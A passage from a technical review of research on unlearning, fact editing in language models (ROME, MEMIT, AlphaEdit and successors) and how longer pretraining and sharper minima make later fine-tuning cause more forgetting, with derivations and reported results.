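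The researchers trained a small language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. For comparison, they trained an identical model on English alone. They also trained a pair of models with 300 million weights on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. To test whether the removal lasted, they trained each model further on the removed material and tracked how quickly the ability returned.

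In their first experiment, they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student trained on the same outputs from random initial weights behaved the same way, but learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

A developer with a clean model to imitate would have no need for unlearning, so Lee and colleagues instead used a model produced by ordinary unlearning as the teacher. One of their methods trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next words when given unwanted material. This cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. They then trained a fresh student on the unlearned model's outputs. The student's training data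 still included Korean text and multiplication problems, but the teacher's outputs for them contained almost nothing to learn.

With all three unlearning methods tested, the removal lasted much longer in the student than in its teacher. In some cases, retraining the student to regain the ability took almost as long as training a model that had never had it. But the result depended on the teacher. RMU worked poorly on arithmetic, leaving the teacher with 62% accuracy on the problems to be kept and 7% on those to be removed, and its student was also less resistant to relearning.

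Training a student from scratch takes about as many steps as the original training. Lee and colleagues reduced the training needed by damaging the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them. In a typical setting, they shrank every weight to 40% of its value, added a little random noise, and trained the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. More damage made the removal last longer but took more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the removal lasted as well as in a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the compute. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text, while filtering requires labels for all of it.

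The approach worked less well for removing the hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP from Gemma-2-2B, Google's model with about 2 billion weights. Removal lasted longer than with unlearning alone, but the model's MMLU score fell by about five points, and other methods achieved a similar balance between lasting removal and MMLU performance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, because they could train on only 0.015% as much text as the model had originally learned from. When they damaged the weights as heavily as in the smaller models, the MMLU score fell to the level of guessing, and their training did not restore it.

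Each student had the same design and number of weights as its teacher, so none of this is compression in the sense of shrinking a network. Distillation alone also does not seem to make removal last. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) use distillation to train a model to answer as it would if a prompt told it to act as though it had never heard of Harry Potter. The student starts from the original model's weights, so it may keep more of the old knowledge than a fresh student would. The improvement in the experiments by Lee and colleagues seems to come from destroying the old weights, wholly or in part.

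Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning first would add little expense for a developer who already plans to distil a model into a smaller one. The smaller student would also start from fresh weights, so the removal should last in it too. It might have less spare capacity for the next correction, but Lee and colleagues did not vary the student's size in their experiments.

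## Repeated fact edits in networks that store facts in shared weights

Facts keep going out of date, so a deployed model may need hundreds or thousands of edits. Each edit changes weights that other facts also use, so it can alter those facts too. The formula behind the most common editing methods gives the size of this side effect within a layer and shows what it depends on.

### A layer as a table of keys and values

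Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They added random noise to the subject of each prompt, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activity at one point in the network. Restoring it in one middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. The feed-forward part of the layers, which processes each token separately, contributed much more to this recovery than attention, which moves information between tokens.

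Meng and colleagues treat W, the weights at the end of the feed-forward part, as a lookup table. The list of numbers that enters W is a key, k, which identifies the subject. The list that comes out is a value, v, which carries the model's stored information about that subject. For every stored fact, Wk = v. All the entries share the same weights, unlike those in a printed dictionary, which each have their own lines.

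Their editing method, ROME, first finds the subject's key, k\*, by averaging the layer's activity over 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name. Next it searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer. Then it replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Ŵ is the edited table. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of many other pieces of text, so C records which numbers in a key tend to be large and which rise and fall together. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the needed change in the value, v\* − Wk\*, divided by a single number. That number cancels when Ŵ multiplies k\*, so the result is exactly v\*. The update is called "rank-one" because it adds one column multiplied by one row. It disturbs the values of the keys in K less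 than any other change that produces v\*, measured by total squared error.

### What an edit does to an unrelated fact

Suppose an unrelated fact has the key kⱼ. Before the edit, the layer produces Wkⱼ. Multiplying Ŵ by kⱼ and subtracting Wkⱼ gives the disturbance:

Ŵkⱼ − Wkⱼ = p · (v\* − Wk\*), where p = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The unrelated value moves in the same direction as the edited one, by a fraction p of the distance, where p ranges from 0 (no movement) to 1 (the full distance).

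The number p measures how much the two keys overlap after whitening, which multiplies each key by C^(−1/2) so that, on average, keys are spread equally across all directions. It is the dot product of the two whitened keys divided by the squared length of the whitened edited key, so it is zero only when the whitened keys are at right angles.

For example, suppose each key has two numbers that vary independently, and the square of the first averages 100 while the square of the second averages 1. The keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction. Whitening divides the first number by 10, which leaves (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are at right angles, so editing one fact does not change the other. A large number that nearly all keys share does no harm, because the editor uses the numbers that differ between keys.

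Some overlap is necessary because the key for "Kazakhstan" differs slightly from one sentence to another, and an edit carries over to a new sentence only if p is close to 1 there. An editor therefore needs keys that overlap almost completely for the same subject and not at all for different subjects.

Now suppose that every edit moves its own value by a distance of 1 and overlaps with some unrelated fact by 0.05. One edit shifts that fact's value by 0.05, which may well leave the model's answer unchanged. The total after many edits depends on their directions:

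| Number of edits | Total shift if all disturbances align | Typical shift if their directions are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 20 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.6 |

When the disturbances point in the same direction, their total grows in proportion to the number of edits. When their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of that number. A shift of 1.6 is larger than the shift that rewrites a fact, but it may do less harm than its size suggests because it doesn't point towards any particular wrong answer.

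Real edits also vary in size. ROME calculates v\* − Wk\* from the current weights, so if earlier edits have disturbed a fact, a later edit to that fact also has to undo the disturbance. This can make the later edit larger, so that it disturbs other facts more.

### Overlap in eleven language models

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived this interference term for long sequences of edits and measured p in eleven models, including three versions of GPT-2, three Pythia models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They chose 128 facts that all the models could complete correctly, recorded the keys in each layer at the last token of the subject, and calculated p for every pair.

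Different facts overlapped in every layer of every model. Most overlaps were close to zero, but a few were much larger than a bell curve would produce. Hu and colleagues measure this shape with kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. Kurtosis was higher in early layers than in later ones, and it tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models store facts with less superposition.

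Kurtosis doesn't measure the size of the overlaps, though. Multiplying every overlap by ten would make every side effect ten times as large but leave the kurtosis unchanged. The distributions do become visibly narrower from GPT-2 Small to GPT-J, which is better evidence. But some narrowing would happen anyway, because larger models have longer keys, and longer random keys tend to be closer to perpendicular. The typical overlap between two random keys is about 0.03 for keys of 1,000 numbers and 0.01 for keys of 10,000.

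The largest overlaps probably have little to do with how the models store facts. In GPT-J's first layer, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap of 1.00, as did Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model handles closely related knowledge in the same way, but a simpler explanation is that the paired names end in the same token. The feed-forward part of GPT-J's first layer receives information only about the current token, so subjects with the same last token have identical keys there. Editing methods usually change later layers, where the key can reflect the whole name.

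Hu and colleagues also edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME. As the edits accumulated, the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it could no longer recall them. They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason long sequences of edits fail, and that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. The mechanism is convincing, but interference would grow that way only if the disturbances from different edits aligned. The overlaps they measured average about zero, which suggests that many disturbances cancel. They also didn't vary the overlap while keeping the model and the edits the same.

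An experiment in *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) comes close to doing that. Editors normally take the key from the last token of the subject. Liu and colleagues instead took it from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", so keys for different facts overlapped far more. After 300 edits to Llama 3 8B, 55% of the edits worked, compared with 97% when the keys came from the subjects. After 2,000 edits, the figures were 0% and 96%. This is the best evidence that overlap between keys causes the failure.

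It also suggests that values would be hard to edit this way. A preference such as honesty has no subject whose name could supply a distinctive key, so an edit to it would have to use something that many prompts share, and would probably disturb much else.

### Confining edits to unused directions

MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, looks for a change Δ to the table that keeps the sum of two errors small:

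‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖².

K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and K₀ holds the keys of the old facts that the edit should preserve. Researchers usually estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. The first term measures how badly the edit fits the new facts, and the second measures how much it disturbs the old ones, so reducing one can increase the other.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes this conflict in theory by dropping the second term and allowing only changes for which ΔK₀ = 0, the same condition that Cosentino's fine-tuning method tries to meet. Such changes act only along directions in which the preserved keys have no component (the null space of K₀). To find these directions, *AlphaEdit* calculates the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ, which measure how large the preserved keys' components are in each direction, and treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero.

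The AlphaEdit paper reports 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made in batches of 100. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 99% of cases, compared with 66% after editing with MEMIT. On neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same, it scored 68%, compared with 52% with MEMIT and 89% before any edits. AlphaEdit thus had considerably smaller side effects than MEMIT, but the score was still 21 points lower than before editing, even though in theory the method leaves preserved facts unchanged.

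Liu and colleagues explain part of this gap. K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no eigenvalues of exactly zero, so no direction is strictly unused. Each edit therefore disturbs the preserved facts slightly, and these disturbances accumulate. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit often disturbed the preserved facts more than MEMIT, which has an explicit penalty for doing so.

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the null space has little to do with AlphaEdit's success. In Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen directions exceeded the cutoff, so AlphaEdit left nearly all directions open to editing. Removing the null-space restriction made almost no difference to the results. The results depended instead on a third term in AlphaEdit's formula, a penalty on the size of the change, which Fang and colleagues had added for stability.

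When Yang and colleagues lowered the cutoff so that the restriction protected more directions, neighbouring facts survived better but far fewer edits worked. They infer that the protected directions also carried information the edits needed, as one would expect if old and new facts share directions. Their own method penalizes changes to each weight according to how strongly that weight affects the model's predictions. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 76% on neighbouring facts, compared with 73% for AlphaEdit, and its edits succeeded slightly more often.

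Differences between editors become much larger over longer sequences. Liu and colleagues made up to 10,000 edits one at a time, with a method that restores MEMIT's penalty to AlphaEdit and adds earlier edits to the protected facts every 1,000 edits. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice:

| Editor | GPT-J, 5,000 edits | GPT-J, 10,000 | Llama 3 8B, 5,000 | Llama 3 8B, 10,000 | Qwen3-4B, 5,000 | Qwen3-4B, 10,000 |
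|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 75% | 27% | 87% | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96% | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BetaEdit | 97% | 86% | 89% | 73% | 90% | 79% |

After 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, Llama 3 8B still scored 57% on the MMLU exam. Removing either of BetaEdit's two additions reduced edit success to zero and the exam score to 10%. Long sequences of edits therefore don't have to ruin a model, even though its keys overlap.

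Other researchers have changed the form of the edit. *EvoEdit* (2025) describes an editor that updates a null space as edits accumulate. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) rotate the values the table produces instead of adding a change to the table. This rotation keeps the overall size of the weights constant. They report that their method edited 12% better than existing methods and that the models kept 96% of their performance on other tasks.

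An editor can also avoid interference by leaving the weights unchanged. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, store new facts as text outside the model, add the relevant ones to the prompt and lower the probability of the old answer. On one test, 95% of edits worked and more than 99% of unrelated answers stayed the same, compared with 91% and 38% for AlphaEdit. Such a method depends on software around the model, so anyone who copies only the weights gets the model without its corrections.

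### Do the unused directions run out?

If a network fills up as it learns, a more fully packed one should have fewer unused directions and tolerate fewer edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the original results at 2,000 edits. But after 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only about half the time, which is no better than chance on this measure. They suggest that the null space may have filled up, though they didn't measure how much of it remained.

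Suresh and Hariharan's later results don't fit a simple capacity limit, because a network with no room left shouldn't improve as edits continue. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered from 48 to 98%, and Llama 3 8B from 49 to 69%. They leave open whether GPT-J's recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's other abilities declined more steadily, with its MMLU score falling from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe, dropped sharply after about 5,000. Thousands of fact edits can therefore change how a model refuses, although a model this damaged may fail the test because it can no longer answer sensibly.

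Llama 3 8B uses only a few dozen directions heavily, despite its training on about 1,900 tokens per weight, but it may have less room for edits than that suggests. An eigenvalue measures how much the preserved facts use a direction in total, so it can be small even when one rare fact depends heavily on that direction. Suppose one key in 100,000 has a component of 10 in some direction and the others have none. If the editor averages over all the keys, the eigenvalue is 100/100,000, or 0.001. That is a tenth of AlphaEdit's cutoff, so the editor would treat the direction as free and could overwrite the fact.

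Comparing models gives some evidence that packing matters, but it is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEdit still worked in GPT-J after 10,000 edits but collapsed within 5,000 in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B. GPT-J, a 2021 model, was trained on roughly 70 tokens per weight, far fewer than the other two, which fits the idea that longer training leaves less room for edits. But GPT-J also scored no better than guessing on MMLU before editing, so it had less knowledge to damage, and MEMIT showed the opposite pattern at 5,000 edits. BetaEdit worked in all three models at 10,000 edits, so AlphaEdit's collapse doesn't show that Llama 3 8B or Qwen3-4B had run out of room.

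Suresh and Hariharan's results at 2,000 edits are also mixed. Scores on neighbouring facts fell by 8 points in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 3 8B, but by only 4 in Qwen2.5-3B, which had far more training per weight than either. They also tested Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which Meta made by pruning an 8-billion-weight model and then training the smaller networks using larger models' outputs. Scores fell by 21 points in the 3B model, no more than in Llama 3 8B, and by 25 in the 1B model. The larger drop in the 1B model may come from its size rather than the pruning.

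All these comparisons mix differences in training with differences in design, size and editor settings. A direct test would apply the same edits to copies of one model saved at several points during training and measure the free directions in each copy.

### How long edits last

Later fine-tuning may undo even edits that do no damage. Cheng and colleagues found that after AlphaEdit had inserted 1,000 facts into Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning cut the edits' success from 93 to 50%. Fine-tuning all the weights instead cut it to 24%. MEMIT's edits lasted better. When each method had inserted 100 facts, LoRA fine-tuning cut MEMIT's success from 86 to 76% and AlphaEdit's from 93 to 58%.

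Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can easily overwrite AlphaEdit's edits because they lie in the null space, the directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, and nothing in the fine-tuning data favors preserving what is stored there. If they are right, edits that avoid disturbing old facts are also less protected from later training. The explanation is uncertain, however, because Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's restriction leaves most directions available for edits.

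Changes to other layers can undo an edit, as can overlap within the edited table. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer, even though the edited weights stayed the same. An edit's success therefore also depends on how the rest of the network produces keys and uses values, which the formula for a single layer treats as fixed.

The original fact often survives an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that ROME and MEMIT mostly suppress the original fact rather than overwrite it. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) recovered about 80% of the original facts after editing, across three models and five editing methods, including AlphaEdit. This matters little for an edit that updates a country's capital, as long as the model keeps giving the new name, but it is a serious problem if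 the edit was meant to remove private or dangerous information.

It also shows that the lookup table is an incomplete picture of how models store facts. If one table held the only copy of a fact, changing its value would erase the old answer. Holmov and colleagues argue that models can retrieve the same fact by several routes, and that an edit produces a signal strong enough to override the other routes. They think this explains why an edited model often fails to update related facts. This redundancy would make it easy to override a fact but hard to remove it.

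### Superposition in uncompressed models

The experiments on repeated edits support the first premise of the case against compression, that a change is safer when it has its own directions. They provide much less evidence about whether compression uses up those directions. The eleven models in which Hu and colleagues found overlapping keys were ordinary released models, not pruned or quantized copies. Superposition is present before a network is compressed, so finding it doesn't show that compression makes the problem worse.

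Compression might leave the overlaps between keys almost unchanged. Storing weights in 4 bits alters each one slightly and may hardly change the keys' directions. That would fit MEMIT's good results in the 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama-3 8B that Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested. MEMIT did much worse in their heavily pruned copies. More overlap between keys could account for some of that, but edit scores alone can't separate it from the other effects of pruning. Measuring p for the same facts in the full model and its pruned copy would show whether pruning increased the overlap.

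## Fine-tuning after longer pretraining

If long training uses up a network's capacity, later copies of a model should be harder to correct than earlier ones. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this with fine-tuning in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, mainly on OLMo-1B, an open language model with about 1 billion weights. Its developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during pretraining, the long initial training on general text.

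### A better base model that fine-tunes worse

Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving on standard tests up to the last checkpoint, at about 3 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six of its checkpoints to follow instructions, using a collection of requests with preferred responses. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that gave the best instruction following.

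After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the responses, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. That is a strong name for a drop of 2 to 3%, but it is surprising that pretraining on 700 billion more tokens made the fine-tuned model worse at all.

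They also fine-tuned the checkpoints to answer questions about images. The later checkpoints learned the new skill better but lost more of their old abilities. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, this loss outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining.

The 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but it may not have trained for long enough. At that point it had seen about 430 tokens per weight, a ratio that OLMo-1B passed at around half a trillion tokens. The larger model would need well over 10 trillion tokens to reach the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to decline.

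The public checkpoints are also flawed evidence because they come from a single run in which the learning rate fell during training. The later checkpoints had seen more text and trained at lower learning rates, and either difference could have made them fragile.

### The same change does more damage

To avoid this problem, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, so all the models ended at the same point in their schedules.

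Springer and colleagues first tried a very simple change, adding random noise to every weight. The same amount of noise raised perplexity on ordinary web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. They call this progressive sensitivity.

Progressive sensitivity need not make a longer-trained model worse overall, since it starts from a lower perplexity. With a little noise, models with more pretraining still had lower perplexity. With more noise, perplexity after the noise was added first fell as pretraining got longer, then rose. The rise began after less pretraining when the noise was larger.

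Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. The distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on how long the model had pretrained. The longer-trained models therefore lost more from moving about the same distance.

A developer would normally choose a learning rate to suit each model, and a fragile model might do well with a lower one. Springer and colleagues found that choosing the rate that worked best on the new task prevented the decline in some cases. With long pretraining, perplexity on ordinary text still got worse in four of six tasks, and performance on the new task got worse in two. Lower rates delayed the damage to old abilities, but the models learned the new task less well.

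For the most part, these networks learn a correction but lose something else, which is the failure the main hypothesis predicts. A network that can no longer learn the new task has a different problem, called loss of plasticity.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides some independent support. It measured how far apart slightly different copies of the same checkpoint ended up after fine-tuning. In two families of language models, including OLMo, longer pretraining could make the copies diverge more. In small image models it had the opposite effect, so longer training does not always cause this fragility.

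### How curvature turns a change into forgetting

Why would the same change do more damage in one network than in another? Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a short derivation. Let L be the loss on the original kind of text, θ the weights after pretraining, and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. For small changes,

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

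The gradient, g, is the slope of the loss at θ. The Hessian, H, is a table that records how quickly this slope changes as each weight moves. Long pretraining brings the weights close to a minimum, where the slope is nearly zero, so the middle term almost vanishes. The loss that the change adds is then

½ΔᵀHΔ = ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ, where κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖².

Forgetting is about ½κ‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change and κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the change.

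Suppose model A has a loss of 3.00 and a curvature of 2 in the direction of some correction. Model B has trained for longer, and has a lower loss of 2.95 but a curvature of 6. Their losses on ordinary text after corrections of different sizes would be:

| Size of the change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| 0.1 | 3.01 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 3.04 | 3.07 |
| 0.3 | 3.09 | 3.22 |

Doubling the size of a change to a model quadruples the damage. Model B is better before the correction and after a small one, but worse after any change larger than about 0.16. This is why the turning point comes earlier with more noise, and it suggests that a heavily trained model can take a small correction safely.

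The formula agrees with Cosentino's condition for a change that causes no forgetting, ΔW·h = 0, because κ is zero for any such change. Random noise moves the weights in all directions, so its average damage depends on the sum of the curvatures in those directions. Fine-tuning follows one path, so a network that is fragile to noise could in principle still have a safe path for a particular correction.

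The formula is an approximation that becomes less reliable for large changes, so its estimate of the damage from a large correction is rough. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to classify news stories, the loss on ordinary text rose well above the formula's prediction. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned small models on computer code and found that the formula usually predicted too much damage.

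### Fuller packing or a sharper minimum?

Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move a little, so a minimum with high curvature is sharp. There are two main explanations for why long pretraining would lead to a sharp minimum.

One explanation is that longer pretraining uses up more of the network's capacity, leaving fewer unused directions for a correction. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes a version of this view in which the better a network of limited size has fitted the old data, the more of that fit it has to lose to fit the new data.

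Springer and colleagues' theory partly supports this explanation. They analysed a simple two-layer network that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but random noise in the weights can then damage that feature, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 1, learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 9 and the noise raises it by 3, so learning the feature helps. For a feature of strength 0.5, learning lowers the loss by 0.25 and the noise raises it by 0.5, so the network would have done better under noise without it.

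In this model, the network becomes fragile as it learns more, whatever the learning rate. It has a separate, non-overlapping direction for every feature, so it never runs out of room. The fragility arises only because fine-tuning can damage more of what the network has learned. The theory therefore supports a link between long training and damage, but not the idea that overcrowding causes the damage.

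The other explanation is the training schedule. Developers usually begin pretraining with a high learning rate and lower it towards the end, because this gives a better base model. A high learning rate also keeps the weights out of sharp minima. If a single weight is at distance x from a minimum with curvature κ, the slope at that point is κx, and a step with learning rate η moves the weight to (1 − ηκ)x. When ηκ is greater than 2, each step takes the weight to the other side of the minimum and further away from it. Training therefore cannot settle in a minimum with curvature above 2/η, which is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 at 0.01.

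In experiments with plain gradient descent, curvature tends to climb until it reaches this limit, 2/η, and then hover around it. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit and lets the curvature climb again. Language models are trained on small batches with optimizers that rescale the step for each weight, and nobody has proved that they behave the same way.

Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in checkpoints of SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion) by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The developers of both models had held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, even as the models trained on more text, and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

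This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network fills up gradually, token by token. But Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and other things change at the end of pretraining, when developers often bring in better data. The loss also falls much faster while the learning rate is falling, so a defender of the packing view could reply that much of the filling up happens then.

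The controlled runs by Springer and colleagues don't separate the effect of more text from the effect of more time at low learning rates either. All of those models ended with a learning rate of zero, but that doesn't rule out the schedule as the cause, because the schedule stretched with the length of the run. The model trained on 128 billion tokens spent 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as the one trained on 4 billion.

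### Pretraining for a flatter minimum

If the schedule causes the fragility, developers can avoid it without training on less text. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights without ever lowering the learning rate. They compared these with models trained on the same text under six ordinary schedules, and searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. The table gives the difference from the best ordinary schedule on each measure. The last column gives the difference in points, averaged over tests of instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness.

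| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score after fine-tuning (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |

In every case, the model trained without decay performed worse before fine-tuning and better after it, even at about 2,000 tokens per weight. The ordinary schedules left the 1-billion-weight model in regions two to three times as sharp as training without decay did. Across the seven schedules, models in sharper regions tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71).

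These gains are small, and they don't show which of the two explanations is right. A model with a higher pretraining loss has fitted its data less closely, so it might fine-tune better because it has more room to improve. A fair test would compare networks that have the same pretraining loss but differ in sharpness.

Watts and colleagues ran such a test using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method for finding weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation per step. They pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, using either SAM or AdamW, a standard optimizer. They then fine-tuned the models on code, mathematics, instructions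 and music.

The models were compared after fine-tuning had taught them the new material equally well. In the 60-million-weight model with the most pretraining, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.5 after standard pretraining and by about 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. This 80% reduction in forgetting is the largest in the study. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining, as one would expect if it prevents the damage that long pretraining does.

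SAM learns a little more slowly, so it might have helped only by acting like a shorter pretraining run. Watts and colleagues therefore also compared 60-million-weight models with equal pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. As pretraining loss fell towards 3.43, the standard models began to do worse after fine-tuning on three of the five datasets, while the SAM models kept improving.

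This is the best evidence that fragility does not depend only on how much a network has learned. Two networks that predict text equally well can lose very different amounts of performance from the same kind of correction. A weaker version of the packing explanation remains possible, because networks with equal loss may still use different numbers of directions. SAM may find an arrangement that leaves more directions free. Sharpness also rose with more pretraining in the SAM models, though more slowly, so the amount of training still seems to matter.

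A higher peak learning rate and a shorter period of learning-rate decay also reduced forgetting. The higher peak helped even at ten times the rate that gave the best base model. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but forgetting was lowest with a decay of 5%, the shortest period tested. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during pretraining, also affects how well a model fine-tunes.

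Watts and colleagues then tried SAM on a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued training for another 50 billion tokens, once with SAM and once with the standard recipe. Before fine-tuning, the two versions were almost equal, averaging 42.9 and 43.2 on a set of standard tests. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the SAM version's average had dropped 31% less than the standard version's. The drop was 22% smaller with a second mathematics dataset and 35% smaller with instructions, but no smaller with music.

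At least part of the fragility seems reversible, because the extra training restored the network's tolerance for change and was only about 1% of the total. So little training should not have done this if 4 trillion tokens had permanently used up the network's spare capacity. A developer could therefore reduce the fragility shortly before release.

Sharpness also matters when developers shrink a model by rounding its weights (quantization), because rounding, like fine-tuning, changes the weights. When Watts and colleagues stored the weights of OLMo-2-1B in 4 bits, the SAM version lost 40% less performance than the standard version. In their small models, 4-bit storage did more damage after longer pretraining. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) describes earlier work that links this damage to more training tokens and, in models with up to 32 billion weights, to the decay of the learning rate. Long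 training can therefore make a network less tolerant of quantization as well as of fine-tuning.

### Making the correction gentler

Someone correcting a finished model can't change how it was pretrained, but they can still influence the second factor in the formula, the size of the change. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 billion weights each at several learning rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, the models trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal activity had moved further from the original model's.

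Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that much of the forgetting others had reported came from the choice of settings. When they taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered its score on that task by 1 point but preserved 9 points on older abilities, compared with the settings that scored best on the new task. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on exam questions, learned more with gentler settings than with harsher ones and lost essentially none of its older abilities. Llama-3.1-8B has a high ratio of training tokens to weights, so a high ratio does not by itself make a correction destructive.

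This also affects how to read the original result. Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best instruction following, and Joshi and colleagues show that this rule can lead to a large loss of old abilities for a marginal gain. A developer correcting a fault would probably give up that gain to keep the old abilities.

The optimizer used for fine-tuning also affects how much a model forgets. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), two small models fine-tuned to the same loss forgot about 1.6 and 2.1 times as much with methods based on Muon, a newer optimizer, as with AdamW.

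*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces a good deal of forgetting to the output weights for tokens that seldom or never appear in the new data. If a model trains only on English legal text, for instance, every training example produces a tiny gradient that makes Korean words less likely. Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, divides each step by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so tiny gradients that all point the same way produce full-sized steps. A small change to the optimizer removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting in models with between 160 million and 12 billion weights, without making them learn the new data less well. Forgetting of this kind is therefore weak evidence about whether a network is full.

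A correction can also begin more gradually. Ordinary fine-tuning drops the old training objective at once and puts the new one in its place. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, instead minimize

(1 − α) · old loss + α · new loss,

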